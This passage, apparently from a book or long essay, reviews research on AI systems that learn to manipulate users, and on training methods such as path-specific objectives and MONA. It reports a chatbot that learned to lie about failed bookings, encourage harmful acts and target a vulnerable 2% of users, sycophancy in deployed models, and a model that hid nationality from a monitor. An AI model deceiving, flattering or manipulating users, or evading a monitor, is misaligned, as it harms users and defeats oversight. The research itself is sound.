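The recommender used Q-learning, a standard method that learns by trial and error how much reward each action eventually leads to. It saw only how many articles it had sent from each source and how many clicks they got, not the user's politics. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their leanings. It then sent mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it went back to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more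 often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Articles couldn't polarize the centrist user, who got mostly centrist ones.

A much cruder recommender scored about as well. It sent random articles for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best. Deliberate polarization therefore added little to the score, but the Q-learning recommender learned it every time the researchers retrained it. With enough training, this simple form of Q-learning converges on the highest-scoring policy, so even a small advantage can determine which policy it learns.

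Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarizing effect on studies of social media users, but they built a greatly simplified version of it into their simulation. Their result shows that a recommender rewarded for clicks can find and exploit such an effect if it exists, but not how strongly real readers react. A field experiment that changed people's feeds and found no change in their opinions would cast doubt on the assumed effect, at least over the period studied, but it wouldn't rule out recommenders learning to exploit an effect that does exist.

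Nobody gave this recommender the goal of polarizing anyone. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, Sparr (2022) examined the related worry that a company might polarize users on purpose, and trained simulated recommenders with rewards designed to encourage manipulation.

### Why earlier fixes did not carry over

Researchers had already proposed fixes for reward tampering, in which a system changes the rule that scores it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these fixes don't work for recommenders. The way the user responds to articles changes, but the scoring rule stays the same, since a click is worth one point both before and after.

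Several of the fixes also assume that the user's true preferences don't affect what the system observes. A recommender can't meet that condition, because it learns from clicks and clicks depend on preferences. If designers hid the clicks, the recommender would have nothing to learn from.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding only the clicks predicted from the user's original opinions. This could work in principle, but people also change on their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of a reader who becomes interested in politics by herself but keeps getting few political articles because the system relies on an old model of her. The student might take a job in week 3 and decide that 60 is enough. An assistant that held her to 75 would be ignoring her own decision. To tell that decision apart from one the assistant had talked her into, a designer would need to know how her goals would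 have changed without the assistant.

### Training a chatbot on thumbs-up

A recommender can only choose among existing articles, whereas a chatbot can write whatever earns a good rating. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a small chatbot would learn from such ratings. They started with Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in almost all of their tests. In each round, the chatbot talked with many users simulated by other language models, which gave the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely.

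The researchers used four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated user brings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | A strong wish to do something harmful, such as taking drugs | To encourage it and leave out the consequences |
| Booking help | A request for a ticket, which fails because of an error the user can't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
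| Advice on a choice | Uncertainty about trying something harmful, such as smoking | To leave out the risks, so that more users tried it |
| Political questions | A political opinion | To agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme with further training. Models from Google's Gemma 2 family, including one about three times the size of the Llama model, also learned harmful behaviour.

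In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot could earn a good rating without changing the user, by agreeing with what the user already wanted or believed. In the advice setting, it had to influence an undecided user's choice. The simulated user then enjoyed the harmful activity and rated the rest of the conversation more highly.

The booking setting comes closest to lowering the student's standard. After failing to book a flight, the chatbot sometimes asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. If she decided against the trip, the failed booking no longer mattered to her, and the chatbot avoided a bad rating.

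These conversations lasted only one or two turns. The researchers also tried up to ten, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much. The experiments therefore don't show whether a chatbot would learn to lower someone's expectations over six weeks.

### When only a few users are vulnerable

Many people would not reward a therapist for encouraging a drug habit. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom preferred sound advice. Even when only 2% rewarded harmful encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage those users and to behave properly with the rest. It told them apart by their background descriptions, which suggested that some were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and others made their own decisions. The result held with different cues.

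An audit of average behaviour could easily miss this. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 20 of them, so even if the chatbot gave them all harmful advice, 98% of the sample would get good advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% vulnerable users scored about the same as the original model.

The researchers also tried to prevent the harm, in one case by mixing ordinary safety data into every round of training. Even when the safety data made up 75% of the training data, it did little to stop the chatbot from encouraging harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. But it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was solved.

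In another attempt, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, removed conversations with harmful replies before the chatbot could learn from them. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped lying about bookings and learned to steer users away from making them. That is harder to detect, because users will eventually notice that a promised ticket hasn't arrived but may never suspect that they were talked out of a trip.

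Reading the chatbot's reasoning would have been a poor safeguard too. When the researchers gave it space to reason before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

### What simulated users can show

These experiments show the effect of training on a particular kind of rating, but they can't show how many people give such ratings, because the researchers wrote the prompts that determined what each simulated user would reward. Williams and colleagues call the advice setting unrealistic because its users reliably enjoyed the harmful choice.

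Williams and colleagues mainly reply that a small minority is enough. The 2% result makes that more plausible, but it still depends on the minority rating harmful replies consistently and on the chatbot being able to recognize those people. Real people may rate rarely, or for reasons unrelated to the advice. But a real company could train for longer and with better methods. Williams and colleagues also cite a separate study with real people, which found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince raters that its wrong answers are right.

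### Sycophancy in deployed chatbots

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, but a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

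OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account also mentions changes to the model's memory and the freshness of its data. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The episode fits Williams and colleagues' results, but so much changed at once that it's hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

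*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) explains how training on human preferences could make a chatbot more agreeable. If people comparing two answers tend to prefer the one that accepts their premise, a reward model trained on those comparisons can learn to score agreement highly. Training the chatbot to raise that score then makes it agree more, even with false premises.

Developers usually train a chatbot first to predict text, then to imitate example conversations, and then to produce answers that people prefer. Much of the chatbot's sycophancy appears before the last stage. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each stage in three openly documented models, using three tests. After training on example conversations, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Preference training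 raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

The answer also depends on what counts as sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of models from five families. Models that had only learned to predict text shifted their answers towards a claim in the question, more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when a user simply objected, but after chat training every model was more likely to give in.

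Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that text-prediction models abandoned correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Their simulated users pushed back with arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues used an objection with no reasons. That may explain much of the difference.

A chatbot's flattery is therefore weak evidence that its developer rewarded flattery, since the chatbot may have learned it from its training text. Neither study tested what happens when a company repeatedly trains a model on ratings from its own users, so neither contradicts the simulated experiments. Flattery also doesn't have to change the user. A student who already thinks her essay is brilliant may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees, and her opinion stays the same.

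### Optimizing for engagement

Some companies reward their chatbots for how much people use them. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta developed 15 versions of the model behind its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Human annotators compared replies by how engaging they were, and Meta trained other models to predict users' reactions, including whether someone would continue a conversation within ten minutes. It then used these comparisons and predictions to train the next version.

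It then randomly assigned users to the new version or the old one for a week. Seven of the eight versions deployed after the public launch increased engagement. The largest gain was a 19.4% increase in the amount of engagement among people who used the characters.

The exception, version 12, shows how a model can learn to score well on a measure without pleasing people. The reward model trained on user conversations rated version 12's replies higher than the previous version's about 71% of the time, well above the usual range of 50–65%. But the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%, and the model overused emojis. Meta now treats an unusually high score from the reward model as a warning.

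Random assignment makes it reasonable to conclude that the better versions caused the extra engagement, but it doesn't show why people stayed. They may have enjoyed better conversations, or the characters may have made them more attached or less interested in talking to anyone else. Any of these would raise the engagement figures, which don't measure what users wanted before or after the week.

### What 1.5 million conversations reveal

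Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of such harm in about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered if her beliefs become less accurate, or if her value judgements or actions stop reflecting her own values. One transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user.

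One version of Claude filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A more capable version rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. In a validation sample, over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's rating. That is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, because "severe" counts as agreement when a person chose "moderate".

Anthropic gives these rates for severe cases:

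- **Distorted beliefs:** about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Claude might confirm a delusion or invent information.
- **Distorted value judgements:** about 1 in 2,100. A user might rely on Claude to decide what is right or wrong.
- **Distorted actions:** about 1 in 6,000. A user might hand over many personal decisions.

Moderate or severe potential for harm was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, someone seemed to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% someone seemed to have acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had written and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since people may regret something later without telling Claude.

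Users asked Claude whether they were in the wrong, whether a partner was manipulative or what to write, and they mostly accepted the answers. Claude most often risked distorting their beliefs by validating what they already thought, and it usually wasn't pushing them towards a goal of its own.

### Why approval is a risky reward

In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when users seemed to have acted against their values or adopted value judgements that weren't theirs, perhaps because these conversations often included regret. It was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief.

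A company that trained on these ratings could therefore find out when advice led to regret, but it would get no warning from a user who still believed what the chatbot had told her.

The ratings don't show that users liked the conversations because of the disempowering parts, since each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody rated an alternative in which Claude had answered differently. A preference model used to train AI systems may also score replies differently than users would. The researchers tested one on 360 invented prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies. For each prompt, they used the model to score up to 32 replies and examined the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more replies didn't make the top one much more or less likely to be disempowering. The preference model therefore didn't prevent disempowering replies, but it didn't encourage them as strongly as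 the raw ratings might suggest.

The researchers also looked at more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Signs of potential disempowerment became more common over that period, rising sharply around June 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were released around then, but the increase unfolded over several months, so the release alone can't explain it. High-risk topics came up more often, and the rate of these signs also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Users may also have complained less about simple errors as models improved, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the sample. Sharma and colleagues say they can't attribute the rise to any one cause.

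### Isolating the incentive

Kasirzadeh and Evans offer a precise test for whether a recommender exploits its ability to change users. Researchers train it once in the ordinary world and once in a world where its recommendations can't affect what users will want. If the two versions ever make different choices in the same situation, the version trained in the ordinary world is exploiting that ability. In a simulation, researchers can create the second world by deleting the rule that lets users change. The centrist user was a rough version of this comparison, because the recommender couldn't polarize that user and didn't try to.

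With real people, there is no such rule to delete. Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations, but had no comparison group and saw each conversation in isolation. Meta had a comparison group, but measured engagement rather than changes in what people wanted. OpenAI changed the reward, but changed other things at the same time.

A trial could help test whether rewarding an assistant for satisfaction makes students easier to please. Students would use one of two assistants that differ only in their reward, with one rewarded for students' satisfaction and the other for their results on unaided tests. After six weeks, both groups would say what mark they would be content with and rate the same set of sample lessons. If the first group accepted lower marks and rated the lessons more highly, the satisfaction reward would have made them easier to please. Researchers would still need to determine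 whether the assistant lowered students' standards as a means to a higher score or as a side effect of constant praise.

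## Training an AI not to use the person as a means

Designers can remove an assistant's incentive to lower a student's standards, even if they never find out whether it did so on purpose. They can train it on a score that leaves out whatever it gains by changing her. Farquhar and colleagues developed a general method for this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. A system trained this way can still change the person, but doing so doesn't raise its score.

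### Which parts of a person are delicate

The method is meant for delicate states. Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world delicate if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are one example.

A state can be subtle for several reasons. A company may have no business enforcing any ranking of the state's possible values, as with someone's politics. A ranking may exist, but designers may not trust themselves to write it down. The law may forbid the reward, since an AI rewarded for moving a share price could be committing market manipulation. Or the state may be the mechanism that hands out rewards, in which case an AI that altered it could also remove the penalty for altering it.

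The student's standards are clearly subtle, because nobody can say in general whether she should be content with 60. Her sleep is less subtle. Most people would agree that seven hours is better than five, although they might disagree about how many late calls with a friend she should give up for an extra hour.

Farquhar and colleagues' method of removing the incentive protects a delicate state, one that deliberate action could harm, only if the state is also stable, meaning that the side effects of the AI's other actions are unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but not when used as a mallet. They also give the example of a program that makes people type out a phrase before deleting their files, which makes accidental deletion rare but won't stop an intruder who wants the files gone.

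It is harder to prove that a state is stable than that it is unstable, since one bad accident can show instability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people already withstand influence from many directions. The persuasion trials don't contradict this, because their models were instructed to persuade, so the trials tested whether beliefs can be deliberately manipulated. Willingness to ask friends for advice looks less stable, because it fell in two of the three groups that talked to Google DeepMind's chatbot for five days, although nobody had asked the chatbot to reduce it. Sleep is plainly unstable, since a lesson that runs over is enough to shorten it.

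### Closing a path

A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action that travel along approved causal paths. For each decision the AI makes, the method works as follows:

1. The designer draws a causal influence diagram and marks the delicate states.
2. The designer closes every path from the action to those states. To close off the student's sleep, it isn't enough to remove the arrow from the assistant's decision to her sleep, because the assistant could still change her calendar and so change when she goes to bed. The arrow from her calendar to her sleep has to go too.
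3. The designer chooses a default action and estimates how the delicate states would develop under it. This is the natural baseline.
4. Training scores each possible action as if the delicate states followed the baseline, whatever the action would really do to them.

In symbols, let U(a, z) be the score when the AI takes action a and the delicate state takes the values z. Let Z(a) be the values that the delicate state would really take after action a, and let ā be the default action. Ordinary training looks for the action with the highest expected value of

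U(a, Z(a))

and path-specific training looks for the action with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z(ā))

The score also depends on what the AI does later, so the method calculates it using the policy the AI currently expects to follow. Strictly speaking, the path-specific effect is the second expression minus U(ā, Z(ā)), the score of the default action. That score is the same whichever action is being evaluated, so leaving it out doesn't change which action scores highest.

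The action a no longer appears inside Z, so the world that training simulates has no path from the action through the delicate state to the score. A control incentive requires such a path, and so does intention as Ward and colleagues define it. Removing the path therefore rules out both a control incentive and intentionally changing the state as a means to a higher score.

Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the baseline. Here is how each might apply to the student's bedtime, which in the earlier example would drift from eleven to one as the exam approached:

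| Baseline | What the designer needs | The student's bedtime |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | A trusted default policy and a simulation of what would happen under it | Simulate six weeks of short afternoon lessons and use the resulting bedtimes |
| State baseline | A rule for how the state tends to develop | Assume that it gets 20 minutes later each week |
| Fixed state | A record of the current state | Assume that it stays at eleven |

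The policy baseline is the most principled, but it needs a good simulation of the student. A fixed state needs only a record, and it works if her state would have changed little anyway. If it would have changed a lot, the assistant's plan won't fit her actual state. For example, an assistant that assumes she goes to bed at eleven might schedule her hardest problems for eight in the morning, even though she was up until one.

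Kasirzadeh and Evans's objection that people change on their own also seems to apply to a fixed state, as when the student takes a job and lowers her target to 60. The designer can avoid this by recording her target again before each decision. The assistant still gains nothing by persuading her to aim lower, because the score for each decision doesn't count that decision's effect on her target.

### The person on the path

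Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated the method in a tiny world where an agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way earns 1 point, because the ice cream has mostly melted when the agent arrives. The short way would earn 10, but a person is standing on the path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no points in itself but clears the path.

An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short way and earns 10 points. For the other agent, the researchers treated the person's position as delicate and used the fixed-state baseline, so training scored every plan as if the person were still on the path. Under that scoring, the short way earns nothing even if the agent barges first, so the agent takes the long way and earns 1 point.

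The designers intend the path-specific agent to earn less, because the reward leaves out something they care about. If they subtract 11 points for pushing someone into a river, the ordinary agent's total falls to −1 and the path-specific agent's stays at 1. In a world this simple, they could have put that penalty into the reward from the start. The method is for cases where nobody knows what the penalty should be, such as when an agent changes what a student wants.

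The path-specific agent doesn't try to keep the person where they are. If the person ends up in the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The researchers tested this with an agent that sometimes acted at random. It occasionally pushed the person in by accident and then took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43, compared with 0.9 under the penalty for barging.

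Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage, because an agent that refused to use the open path would do worse without helping anyone. Similarly, if the student starts going to bed earlier of her own accord, her assistant can give her harder morning lessons. But an agent trained like this would also get no reward for helping the person out of the river, even if this world had an action for doing so, which it doesn't.

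### What closing sleep does to the student

The same gap matters more for the student, whose sleep the assistant can damage without trying. The table below recalculates the assistant's score from the invented marks in the earlier example, with different paths closed. A closed path doesn't count toward the score, although it still affects her real mark.

| Action | Real change in her mark | Score with sleep and schedule closed | Score with only schedule closed |
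|---|---|---|---|
| Short lessons | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Late lessons | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Earlier bedtime | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Cleared evenings | 9 | 0 | 0 |

With both paths closed, the assistant no longer gains by clearing her evenings or moving her bedtime. It chooses late lessons, which score 7 because they teach her the most. But the lost sleep takes 3 marks off, so her mark rises by only 4. Short lessons would have raised it by 5 and let her sleep.

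Under ordinary training, the user's lost sleep lowered the score for late lessons. Closing the path from her sleep to the score removes the control incentive on sleep, so the AI no longer has an incentive to use her sleep or to protect it. An influence incentive remains, because the only action with the highest score changes how she sleeps.

If the designer opens the path through sleep and keeps the one through her schedule closed, late lessons drop to 4 and the earlier bedtime ranks first with 6. Her mark rises more than it would with any of the lessons, but she learns nothing, and the assistant she asked for exam help is now managing her bedtime.

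The calculation can't show which of these designs is better, because that depends on whether the assistant has any right to try to change her sleep and on how much late lessons would harm her. Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a "complicated ethical decision", and the student's case shows how much that choice matters. The designer makes this decision when choosing which paths to close, and training then puts it into effect.

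A designer could also count the marks she loses by sleeping less but not those she gains by sleeping more. Short lessons would then score highest with 5, late lessons would score 4, and the earlier bedtime would score nothing. Many people would probably prefer this result to the other two. But this method protects her sleep only as far as her mark depends on it, so an assistant could still keep a student up late if she did well in exams on five hours a night.

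Krueger and colleagues distinguish having no incentive to change someone's preferences from having an incentive to preserve them. They think the first is often preferable, because people should be free to change their minds when they meet good arguments or evidence. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, describes a case where having no incentive to change opinions isn't enough. If political campaigners post extreme material on a platform, a recommender that ignores its effect on users' opinions has no incentive to withhold it. Penalizing the recommender when opinions move away from a baseline creates that incentive, but also an incentive to control what users think so that their opinions don't change.

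### Testing the method on a recommender

Farquhar and colleagues also tried their method on the simulated news recommender that Krueger and colleagues had built to study how systems change their own users. At each step, a user arrives, the recommender chooses a type of article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The user then becomes more interested in the chosen topic, and more or less likely to come back, depending on how interesting the choice was. Krueger and colleagues based the first change on evidence that people find a false story more believable once they have seen it, and the second on the tendency of inflammatory outlets to attract some readers and drive others away.

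A recommender in this world can improve its predictions by learning what users like, by making users more predictable, or by losing the unpredictable ones. Ordinary training adjusted each recommender after every step, so it couldn't reward a choice for its later effect on users. But users' interests drifted faster and further once the researchers began replacing the least accurate recommenders with copies of the most accurate.

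With this selection, accuracy also rose faster and the mix of users changed more quickly. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time. Less accurate ones caused less drift with selection than without it, perhaps because a recommender has to predict fairly well before it can benefit from more predictable users. Some drift was certain because the researchers had written it into the rules, but the experiment shows that selecting the most accurate recommenders can add to it without any change in what counts as success.

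In their version, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, on the view that a recommender may earn loyalty through good service but shouldn't cultivate people's tastes. They changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. Instead of each recommender's real results, they used the results it would have had if users' interests had followed a baseline. They tried all three kinds of baseline:

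- For the policy baseline, they simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations.
- For the state baseline, they assumed that each user's favourite topic would become slightly more of a favourite at every step.
- For the fixed state, they used the interests that users started with.

All three slowed the drift by similar amounts over 100 repetitions, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same. The change in users' loyalty also stayed about the same, as the researchers intended. Training took less than 15% longer.

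As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues had tried moving each recommender to a different set of users at every step. This looked good at first because it slowed learning, but it later led to more drift because the recommenders ended up more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics again and again. Farquhar and colleagues add that each recommender eventually returned to users it had already influenced, so moving it weakened the incentive without removing it.

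The researchers' method slowed the drift in users' interests but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed those interests somewhat, because in this world people always become more interested in whatever they see. An accurate recommender changes them more, simply by recommending well. Since interests here are not stable, removing the incentive to change them can't guarantee that they are safe. It is also hard to say whether the remaining drift was harmful, because the researchers had no account of what users' interests ought to be and so couldn't grade it as they could with the person in the river.

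The simulation made the method easier to apply because the researchers knew exactly how articles changed interests and could calculate what users would have clicked on under the baseline. A company would have to estimate that from real users' behaviour.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Several earlier proposals work similarly, and Farquhar and colleagues present most of them as special cases of their own. Taylor's *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (2016) develops an idea from the AI researcher Chris Olah. Taylor's AI maximizes a quantity while treating one variable, such as whether anyone presses its shutdown button, as if the AI's choice couldn't affect that variable.

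In Taylor's example, the AI has four options:

- It can shut down at once.
- It can press the button and then shut down.
- It can make ten paperclips, which leads people to press the button.
- It can destroy the button and make nine paperclips.

If nobody presses the button, the AI earns a point per paperclip. If somebody does, it earns 10 points if it shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and nothing for either of the paperclip options. Destroying the button is never its best choice, because the AI treats the chance of a press as fixed. Destroying the button would therefore gain it nothing and leave it with one fewer paperclip.

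But no other single option is best either. If the AI plans to shut down, nobody will press the button, and given an unpressed button it should make paperclips. If it plans to make ten paperclips, people will press the button, and given a pressed button it should shut down. The only consistent plan is to do each half the time. This happens because the AI's plan determines whether the button is pressed, which the AI then takes as given. Farquhar and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring a baseline that doesn't depend on the policy being trained. *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* offers another way to make the ignored variable independent of the AI's action, but this also needs an assumption about how the AI would normally act.

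The closest earlier proposal for protecting users is Everitt and colleagues' frozen preference model, which scores a recommender by the user's original opinions. This amounts to a path-specific objective with a fixed state. Carey describes a variant that uses the opinions the user would have had after seeing inert posts, which is closer to a policy baseline.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) criticizes such proposals, and a reader's comment on it gives an example of what freezing can achieve. A recommender offers a user five posts in a row, and she leaves the site the first time a post doesn't appeal to her. She has a 50% chance of clicking on a cat post. She has only a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post, but if she does, she becomes so fond of pandas that she clicks on every panda post after it.

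Five cat posts would get about 0.97 clicks on average. Five panda posts would get 2, because in the 40% of cases where she clicks on the first one, she clicks on all five. A recommender that maximizes clicks therefore shows her pandas. If the calculation treats her opinions as frozen, every panda post has a 40% chance of a click and the expected total for pandas falls to about 0.66. The recommender then shows her cats, which get less than half as many clicks on average as pandas would have.

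The same reader doubts that real recommenders could do this accurately. They usually estimate someone's opinions from the clicks of many similar users, most of whom the recommender has already influenced. Showing each person only one post would avoid this problem but leave very little data to learn from.

### What experiments can't measure

More data would not fully solve the problem. Suppose a lesson tonight teaches the student a method she will need in the exam. Once she understands it, she stops worrying and sleeps better for the next month. Her new knowledge then raises her mark both directly and through her sleep. To score the lesson without counting its effect through sleep, a designer needs to know what mark she would get if she knew the method but slept as she would have without knowing it.

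No trial can show this effect, because a trial can only compare students who had the lesson with students who didn't. It can't combine the knowledge a student would have in one case with the sleep she would have in the other. Farquhar and colleagues cite a proof that experiments alone can't identify a path-specific effect when one variable lies on both an open and a closed path, as the student's knowledge does here. Such overlap occurs in almost any task that takes more than one step.

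Researchers can get an answer by adding assumptions. In a simulation, they can set each variable separately, so the calculation is exact, but only for the simulated person. Carey points to work by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues that infers people's changing preferences from gradual shifts in what they click, given assumptions about how preferences drive clicks.

Farquhar and colleagues note that all three kinds of baseline estimate remove the control incentive, because none of them depends on the action that training is scoring. A bad estimate of the student's sleep will therefore lead to badly planned lessons, but not to a plan to change her sleep. All three require the designer to observe the delicate state at least partly, which is harder for a standard or a belief than for a bedtime.

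The analysis also depends on the diagram, since Carey shows that the same software can have a control incentive in one diagram and lack it in another. A common kind of system learns to predict the long-term reward of each action and then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the diagram treats the whole system as the agent, the agent has an incentive to control what happens next, because that determines its reward. If the diagram treats only the last step as the agent, the agent just picks the highest prediction, and what happens next looks like a side effect. The system behaves the same way in both cases, so a designer could remove the incentive from the diagram without making the user any safer.

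### When a correlated variable reopens the path

Armstrong and Gorman mainly argue that a system can learn to manipulate people through a path even after its designer has closed that path. Their example is a mobile game that matches each new player against a stronger opponent, so that the player loses and buys the opponent's weapon. The game sells a plain longsword and a flashy, expensive mace that is no better. Players who lose to the mace come to overrate it. The designer objects to this and closes the path that runs through the player's opinion of the weapons.

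But a player who loses to the mace also learns something about how to fight with one, and the path from that knowledge to a purchase is still open. In the data, the player's opinion and knowledge always change together, so the system can't tell which of them led to the purchase. If it attributes the purchase to the opinion, closing the path through opinion works. If it attributes the purchase to the knowledge, it predicts that players will buy the mace even with their original opinions, and it keeps matching them against opponents with maces.

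The student's assistant could run into the same ambiguity. Suppose the designer has closed the path through her standard but left the path through her mood open. If every talk about realistic expectations both lowers her standard and calms her down, the assistant may attribute her higher ratings to the calm and keep giving the talks. Armstrong and Gorman's argument doesn't show how often this would happen. A designer could reduce the risk by collecting cases where one change happens without the other, such as students who calmed down after a good night's sleep and still wanted 75.

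The other obvious remedy is to close the second path as well. The reader with the panda example tried this for the game and found that closing each further path makes the system worse at its job, until the designer might as well choose opponents at random. A tutoring system would reach that point early, because a lesson works by changing the student.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, found both the benefit and the cost of this kind of training in two small games. In the first, a player who is usually strong but sometimes weak can defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only a weak player. Ordinary training taught the player to always defend, so that the opponent would think it was strong. When training gave the player no credit for influencing the opponent's decision, it gained nothing by bluffing and retreated when weak.

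In the second game, one player knows a number and sends a message to the other, who guesses the number. The first player scores when the guess is right, but in a tenth of rounds it can score more by misleading the second. With the path through the guess closed, the first player stopped misleading the second, but it also learned nothing, because it could score only by influencing the guess. A tutor with the path through the student's knowledge closed would learn nothing for the same reason.

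The researchers did better with a second method, which they call shielding. During training, a checker tested each new policy for deception and kept the last honest policy if the new one failed. The player then learned to report the number truthfully. Unlike closing a path, shielding separates honest from dishonest influence. However, the checker needs an exact definition of deception and has to test every possible situation, which is easy in a game with few situations but impractical for six weeks of conversation.

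### Language models

Tests of path-specific objectives have mostly used small simulated worlds like these. The most similar method tested on language models is MONA, the short-sighted training described earlier, which Farquhar and colleagues tried on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. Because MONA doesn't reward the model for anything that happens after the current step, a designer doesn't have to decide which later states are delicate. But a path-specific objective could leave a tutor with a direct incentive to improve the student's knowledge over six weeks, while a tutor trained with MONA would teach her only because a teacher had approved the plan.

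In one experiment, a model rewrote loan applications and then decided on them. The applicant's nationality affected whether the loan would perform well, but a monitor checked the rewritten text for any reference to it. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the nationality in the text where the monitor missed it, and then use it in the decision. With MONA, the model didn't learn this, because its reward for rewriting didn't depend on the success of the decision.

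The protection depends on the overseer judging each step before seeing how it turns out. When the researchers let approval depend on outcomes, the model could learn such tricks again. A teacher who approved lesson plans after looking at the student's latest satisfaction ratings would again reward the assistant for raising them. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider today's risks limited and MONA may make the systems less capable.

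Neither method removes habits a model learned elsewhere. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may still do things that its reinforcement learning never rewarded. A chatbot that learned flattery from its training text could keep flattering the student even after its designer had removed every way for flattery to increase its reward, and this might lower her standards.

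## Limiting how far a person may be changed

Designers could also limit the change itself, whether it comes from an incentive, a habit or an accident. The strictest limit would forbid an AI from moving the user off her natural baseline at all. That would rule out teaching and therapy, where, as Carroll and colleagues point out, changing the person may be the main reason to build the system. A designer who wants to allow some changes has to decide which version of the user should judge them.

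### Eight ways to choose a judge

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI whose user can change. The objectives differ in which version of the user has the authority to evaluate what the AI does.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | What it rewards | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Satisfaction as it happens | The AI may gain by making her easier to satisfy |
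| Final reward | The person at the end | Approval in hindsight | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | What she wanted then | It can lock in old wishes, and can still change her |
| Natural shifts reward | The person she would have become without the AI | What that person would want | It gives up on improving her natural path, and can still change her |
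| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment | Satisfaction, but only from policies that leave her natural path unchanged | Often only inaction is left |
| Myopic reward | The person now | The current step alone | It allows quick influence such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer considers correct | What that version wants | Somebody has to choose the version, and the AI can still change her |
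| ParetoUD | Every version she could become | Policies that no version ranks below inaction | Often only inaction is left |

Constrained real-time reward forbids the AI from influencing the person. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, the AI's best option under this constraint was to do nothing.

Final reward, at the other extreme, favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist even if the AI has only one step, because the converted Bob gives that step 100 points, while an unconverted Bob would have given inaction 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles this objective, since people rate a reply after it has affected them.

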